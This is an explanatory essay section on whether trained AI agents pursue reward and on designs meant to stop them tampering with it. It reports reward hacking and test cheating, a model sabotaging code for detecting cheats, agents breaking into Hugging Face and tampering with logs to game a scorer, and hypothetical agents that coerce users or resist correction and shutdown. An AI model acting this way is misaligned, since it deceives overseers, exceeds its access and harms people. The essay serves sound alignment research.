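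Armstrong and his colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of this problem in a 4 × 3 grid. Money lay one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent gave each career a probability of one half. The researchers defined the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursued whichever career the mother would name if asked.

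| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it credits itself with | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
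| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent asks a pointless question only because its formula requires the mother's answer to be part of the history. In the second row, the agent knows what it would hear and avoids hearing it, because a definite answer would take away the half-share of the banker's reward.

A weaker condition, which the paper calls unriggable, requires only that no policy can change the expected reward function, but this isn't enough. For example, suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite reward, so that it earns 1 by losing. White's victory and Black's victory are each still the goal half the time, so the expected reward function is unchanged. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent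 will reverse its reward.

The counterfactual agent in the grid illustrates a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging one, because the forgery is not evidence about what would have happened.

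This removes the motive to steer the learning, but the designers have to choose the imagined situation. In the grid, they made the mother the authority by imagining an agent that walks straight to her. They also have to define "asking" and "parent", which the paper leaves aside. And an operator may notice and correct a mistake only because of something the agent has done. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may ignore such a correction, since nobody would have made it in the imagined situation.

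Armstrong and his colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An operator who wants protection against manipulation therefore gives up some ability to correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

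### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Another way to keep the goal out of the agent's reach is to locate it in a person. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this into cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an example of an assistance game. A person and a machine both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

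In the formula, $\theta_*$ represents what the person really wants. The agent can use an operator's key press as evidence about $\theta_*$, but it doesn't maximise key presses. A press that the agent has forced provides no evidence about $\theta_*$, so the agent gains nothing by forcing one. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those for the current reward function, such an agent can have an incentive to influence the person's messages only to make them more informative. In their grid, the agent goes straight to the user, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them.

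An agent that wants information can do harm to get it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. The agent has a reason to hold back if it counts the user's distress as a loss under $\theta_*$, but it has to know enough about the user's preferences to count it that way.

The harder problem is interpreting behaviour. The agent never observes $\theta_*$, so it can't learn from experience how a person's choices depend on it, and the designers have to specify that relationship. They often assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the choice's value to the person.

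An agent might be unsure which of two treatments a patient prefers, where the preferred one is worth 2 to the patient and the other 0. If the patient picks treatment A, the odds that A is the preferred one rise from even to about 7.4 to 1 ($e^2$). Three such choices raise them to about 403 to 1. But if the patient picked A because the agent's description was frightening, the formula gives the same odds. Everitt and colleagues observe that a model of this kind doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. An agent with a wrong model may also dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative.

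In an assistance game, the person supplies the goal through their choices, and the designers specify how the agent infers the goal from them. If the designers are wrong about how people choose, more observation won't fix the mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that a person who plans perfectly for a goal behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst plan for it, and that favouring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one. An agent that treats reward as a message about a hidden goal can likewise keep misinterpreting that message however much evidence it receives.

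### Mistaking a means for an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage a small mistake of this kind can do. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she enjoys them more or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

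A widely used method learns a reward function from people's choices between short records of behaviour, assuming that people prefer the record with more reward. But people also prefer a record that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, then given enough data, the method learns how promising each state is and treats that as the reward.

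The main example has three states. Waiting is worth 0, a necessary but unpleasant state (the means) is worth −1, and the goal is worth a large amount, say 20. From the means, the agent can reach the goal or stay put, and after reaching the goal it returns to waiting. If a waiting agent has a 1 in 100 chance of moving to the means at each time step, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step.

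If the learned reward is 93 per cent true reward and 7 per cent promise, the unpleasant step's learned reward rises from −1 to about 0.37, because the step leads straight to the goal and is therefore very promising.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reaching the goal | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Stay at the unpleasant step | −1.00 | 0.37 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the unpleasant step and does as badly as possible, even though it hasn't tampered with its reward function, its camera or the person who taught it.

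The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to reach again and the means is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute but never works up to a cure, because cured patients stop coming. An agent that learns to value steps towards its own shutdown might likewise stay switched on to keep taking them.

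The theorem about severe harm applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly. The result about learning concerns a method that ignores people's foresight. An agent in an assistance game can model a person who plans ahead, so it could recognise vegetables as a means to health. It would also need to know what Alice believes about vegetables, since a false belief would lead her to choose a means that doesn't serve her end. Marklund and colleagues offer no method for separating means from ends and doubt that a perfect separation will be feasible. In the example above, the agent abandons the goal once promise makes up a little more than 6 per cent of the mixture.

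## Whether trained AI systems pursue reward as AIXI does

AIXI pursues reward by definition. Developers use reward to train language models and robots' neural networks, but what these systems pursue after training is an empirical question.

If trained systems don't pursue reward, there is less reason to expect them to seize the reward button, but the operator also has less control over them. The operator could still change such a system through further training, but the prospect of losing reward would not deter it.

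### From a rewarded action to a changed weight

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of adjustable numbers called weights. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, change the weights by trial and error. The network gives each available action a probability, the computer draws one action at random according to these probabilities, and a reward $r$ arrives. The training program then changes each weight $w_i$ by

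$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\,r\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The derivative measures how much a small increase in that weight would have raised the logarithm of the probability. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. (Practical methods usually subtract an average reward first, so that disappointing results make an action less likely.)

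Take a tidying robot whose network has two inputs. One is 1 when rubbish is in view, and the other is 1 when the operator is standing at the reward button. The robot either drops the nearest object in the bin or does nothing, and it uses the bin with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

Both weights start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 1. During training, the rubbish and the operator always appear together, and the operator gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses the bin. Each reward adds $1-p$ to both weights.

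| Rewards so far | Each weight | Chance of using the bin, both present | Chance with only one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 82% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 87% | 72% |

After three rewards, the robot will probably bin rubbish when the operator is away, and it is equally likely to bin something that isn't rubbish when the operator is there. The rewards did not distinguish between the two cues, just as a thousand correct entries did not change AIXI's odds between the task and signal hypotheses.

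Given enough time, AIXI would run an experiment to find out which cue determined its reward. The robot's network has no reason to, because it doesn't estimate future reward or compare plans. The reward appears only in the training program's calculations. Once the developers stop training, the weights no longer change, and the robot keeps tidying even if no further reward arrives.

Suppose the reward button is now within the robot's reach, and a separate weight gives the robot a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing it at each opportunity. The robot has a 90 per cent chance of going through a hundred opportunities without pressing the button. In that case training never strengthens the tendency to press, however much reward a press would have brought, whereas AIXI would press as soon as it expected to gain by it. If the robot does press the button by accident, the chance of another press rises to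 0.27 per cent after a reward of 1, or to 96 per cent after a reward of 10.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case that trained systems do not pursue reward as AIXI does. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents.

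The essay *Utility ≠ Reward* had already pointed out that training uses reward to optimise an agent, which need not itself be trying to optimise reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies the alignment of brain-like AI, had also remarked that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if agents trained this way made plans to maximise future reward. Turner thought that many experts actually believed it, as he had while writing his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory.

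He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something an agent must enjoy. An AI that has learned to put rubbish away may well discover that pressing a button triggers an update to its network. But its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and he sees no reason it should want the update.

An AI trained to pick up rubbish may even have a reason not to press its own reward button, as Dai's paperclip machine did. Pressing it would strengthen the AI's tendency to press buttons, so the AI would later leave rubbish lying about. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading because they have come to care about other things, such as their dogs.

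Textbook theorems show that, under certain conditions, a learning agent ends up with the best possible policy for its reward, but Turner argues that these conditions don't hold in the real world. One standard method keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly updates each value using the values of the states that can follow. If a drug on the other side of the world would bring a huge reward, the method eventually raises the value of all the states that lead to it, so the agent sets off to get the drug from wherever it is. But a real agent learns only from what it has tried, and one that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

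Another argument that training produces reward optimisers is that it selects whatever earns the most reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. If agents get reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek the goal or red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people don't make that their aim.

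These arguments show that reward seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it could still be likely in some systems. Turner accepts that an agent which already acts on thoughts like "this will be rewarding" could become a reward optimiser, since training would reinforce those thoughts. He suggests preventing an AI from hitting the button by accident early on by keeping the button away from it until it can foresee the effects. He later added a note that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods in which the agent doesn't use a model of its environment.

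Turner agrees with the pessimists about AIXI itself. He writes that it will always kill you and then wirehead forever, unless you give it something like a constant reward function. He denies that this matters in practice, because he knows of no kind of trained intelligence that approaches AIXI in the limit.

Even if Turner is right, the operator would probably still lose control of the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to produce the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. An AI that valued tidying would take the button so that no one could use it to train that value away.

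### Cohen's reply

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen gave two answers to Turner's essay. One was about wording. He thinks that if he says an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, and someone else says the agent just wants to win at chess, they are describing the same agent. He prefers his wording because it makes clear how large a bias the agent must have to ignore every other explanation of its reward.

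Cohen's other answer was that an agent with a goal fixed during training would be unable to do some tasks. In his example, an agent playing unfamiliar video games has to treat something on the screen, such as the score, as information about what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that information, just as an agent could interfere with the camera's view of the magic box. The same is true of a personal assistant that treats "perfect, that's great" as a sign that it has understood its user. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to earn reward.

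This reply is strong when an agent must keep learning its goal while it works. It is weaker for a network that is no longer being trained or scored, though Cohen expects such networks to be of limited use in some settings. And an assistant that treats praise as information might care about the praise or about the work that earned it, since its training could have reinforced either.

He also disputed the comparison with evolution. Evolution is slow, and it can test a tendency only in people who live and have children. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for evolution to adapt people to them. A training program with a learned model of the world can generate imaginary cases, including cases where the usual signs of reward do not match the reward, and train the network on those.

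The tidying robot probably never pressed the button during training, so it was never rewarded for pressing it. If a world model predicted a high reward for pressing, the training program could reinforce that action even though the robot had never tried it. Better training methods could therefore bring a network closer to AIXI, although developers who understood the problem could leave such cases out of training or give them no reward.

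### When the network already knows about reward

In 2022, Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what turned out to be the important case, reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained to predict a vast amount of human text. By December 2025, he had dropped an old argument that reward could not become a network's main aim because the network would learn about tidying long before it learned what reward was.

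A language model has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may already produce thoughts about getting reward, which training could then strengthen. Its training data also includes many stories in which clever AIs try to maximise their reward, and it could come to imitate them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

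Training on many tasks may make a general aim stronger than specific ones. Suppose the robot's network gets ten tasks, each with its own cue, plus one cue that is always present, such as "this will score well". All weights start at 0, and the network does each task once, for a reward of 1 each time. By the earlier formula, the weight on the shared cue grows to 2.26, while the weights on the specific cues end up between 0.10 and 0.50. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, but noted that training on broad tasks also favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

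"Do what the instructions ask" would also be present every time, and would gain as much weight as "this will score well". Their weights diverge only when training rewards the network for scoring well without following the instructions. A successful cheat of this kind strengthens the tendency to seek a score but not the tendency to follow instructions, which is roughly the effect the operator's slip had on AIXI.

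A developer could also produce a reward seeker on purpose. Byrnes has compared this to giving an AI a few doses of an addictive drug and then making it work for the next one. The operator would gain leverage over the system, but would also give it AIXI's motive for taking control of the reward button.

### What cheating in current systems shows

Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way they didn't intend. The term covers exploiting the way a task was specified, for example by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. It also covers tampering with the reward itself, where the model alters the number used in its training. Turner argues that nearly all the reported cases are of the first kind, and so don't contradict his essay.

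A model's written reasoning doesn't settle its motive either. A sentence such as "To get a higher reward, I should do this" may express a wish for reward, but it may also be a loose way of saying "do well", or a phrase the model has picked up from texts about AI.

One Anthropic experiment tested for tampering directly by training models on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming, then giving them access to the code that computed their reward. The models changed that code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his prediction, and it is some support, but the models did occasionally tamper without having been trained on tampering itself, and the result is weak evidence about far more capable systems.

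In a larger Anthropic study from November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other settings. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its answers about how to appear better behaved than it was.

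The cheating shows that the model pursued the tests' score, or had at least learned habits that raised it. The sabotage earned the model neither reward nor a higher score, so pursuit of either does not explain it. When the researchers repeated the training and told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

That comparison is good evidence for part of Turner's view. The two models behaved similarly in training and received similar rewards, but they turned out differently because the instructions had changed what the cheating meant. An operator who knew only the rewards could not have told the models apart. AIXI, by contrast, would have had the same aim in both cases.

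AI systems now cheat often enough to interfere with measurements of their abilities. One such measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

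According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate by an order of magnitude, far beyond the length of the longest task.

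METR's account is unflattering, even though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication. The finding shows that the model often tried to pass without doing the task as METR intended, but not that it tried to change a training reward. A model that wanted reward for its own sake could produce the same record as one that had only learned to get programs through tests.

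The strongest evidence that trained systems can behave more like AIXI comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

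Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, describes what led up to this. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

These agents were pursuing a score, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done, which is similar to putting the piece of paper between the magic box and the camera. But a test score doesn't always feed back into training, so the agents may have had no reward to gain. They may have learned to aim for good scores during training, where a good score usually came with a high reward.

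An investigator's essay about the incident first appeared on Planned Obsolescence. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful for doing so. This is plausible if the agents thought their task was to pass the test, but if they thought it was to find real weaknesses in software, faking a pass would not have helped them complete it.

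Turner has proposed a test that could separate these explanations, in which an agent must choose between raising its reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without raising the signal. He would accept that he was wrong if a system chose the signal more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, tried to influence the signal itself, and had come to do so through ordinary training, with no instruction to maximise reward. He counts deceiving the process that assigns reward as influencing the signal, so the July agents came close to meeting that condition, but their attack did not involve the choice his test requires.

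The distinction between reward and score may matter less for an operator than for the theory, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers to get a high score is dangerous whether or not it cares about the reward used in training. The remedy does depend on the distinction. Better scorers and training tasks may help against a learned habit of cheating, but an agent that wants the reward signal itself would have reason to interfere with any scorer.

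### Rewards from users and the world

One research programme would make reward central again. David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences. An expert might reject an unusual cake recipe, but the person who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty. A health assistant could learn from heart rate and sleep, and a science agent could learn from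 measurements of carbon dioxide.

This is a good answer to part of Dai's question about who evaluates the agent, because people can often judge a result when they couldn't have judged the plan. But judging results doesn't help with harm that nobody measures or that appears only after the reward has been given. Each measurement also still reaches the agent through a sensor or a report, as the magic box's number did.

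Silver and Sutton propose letting users choose the goal through a second neural network, which computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. The reward function might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the reward function over time. The system optimises user feedback at the upper level and the measurements selected by the reward function at the lower level.

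A person still directs the agent through reward, but gives occasional corrections instead of judging each action. Silver and Sutton think this could make the agent safer. If it started turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, but admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

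They also want agents to pursue goals over months or years. This gives up the protection of a short horizon, and they acknowledge that it leaves people fewer opportunities to intervene. But they expect that waiting for physical experiments, such as drug trials, will slow even very capable agents.

The proposal does not specify whether the agent plans for its present reward function or for the users' feedback. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has a reason to prevent users from changing that function, like the rock-collecting agent that avoided its user. An agent that plans for the users' feedback has a reason to influence that feedback. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one may view human feedback as the agent's single overall objective, which would make it the second kind of agent. Their sketch does not include Everitt and colleagues' solution, an agent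 that plans as if its reward function would never change.

### Byrnes's criticism

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but argues that the plan for directing it will fail. An agent with the fitness reward could force its user to exercise forever, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes signs of happiness and distress, the agent can increase its reward by forcing people to show the right signs, or by altering people so that they show them.

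Users would remove a paint shaker once they noticed it, but the agent could still earn more by using one. Suppose honest coaching earns 0.7 a day, the shaker earns 1, and the user finds it after thirty days and closes the loophole. If the agent can then go back to honest coaching, it collects 264.5 over the year, compared with 255.5 if it had never used the shaker. It would gain more by hiding the shaker for longer.

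Byrnes's main objection is to the two-level design. He pictures it as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad", which a smaller learning system uses to decide how much weight to give each of, say, a hundred measurements. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever method of choosing among combinations of those measurements doesn't help if every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

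He says reinforcement learning has succeeded so far because developers can train an agent, see it do something they didn't want, switch it off, change the reward and try again. This works as long as the agent can't plan around it, but an agent that is good enough at planning will treat being switched off or edited as another obstacle.

In the trained agents Byrnes has in mind, unlike in AIXI, a learned value function judges plans, and the reward only corrects that function afterwards. The value function and the reward can disagree, as when somebody refuses an addictive drug. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, has in effect edited the reward to match learned values. Byrnes points out that a programmer would see such an edit differently if an AI made it. If an AI's plan to edit its reward function or copy itself elsewhere succeeds even once, later correction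 comes too late.

This argument incorporates much of Turner's, but its conclusion is still pessimistic. A trained agent might leave its reward alone because it has other aims, but those aims could differ from the operator's, and the agent could then resist the operator's attempts to correct them.

Silver and Sutton's defenders can reply that a young agent is too weak to force anyone to praise it. While its values were forming, it would get good feedback only by pleasing people honestly, and it might come to value doing so. This could happen, and it is more plausible for a trained network than for AIXI, whose aim can't change. But the agent's good behaviour wouldn't show whether it valued honest work or the praise that followed.

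Byrnes is more hopeful about today's language models, which take much of their behaviour from human writing. He accepts their apparent kindness as some evidence of good character, but thinks this evidence doesn't apply to agents that learn mainly from reward. He believes that a reward function which produces real compassion probably exists, since something in the human brain produces it, but nobody yet knows how that part works.
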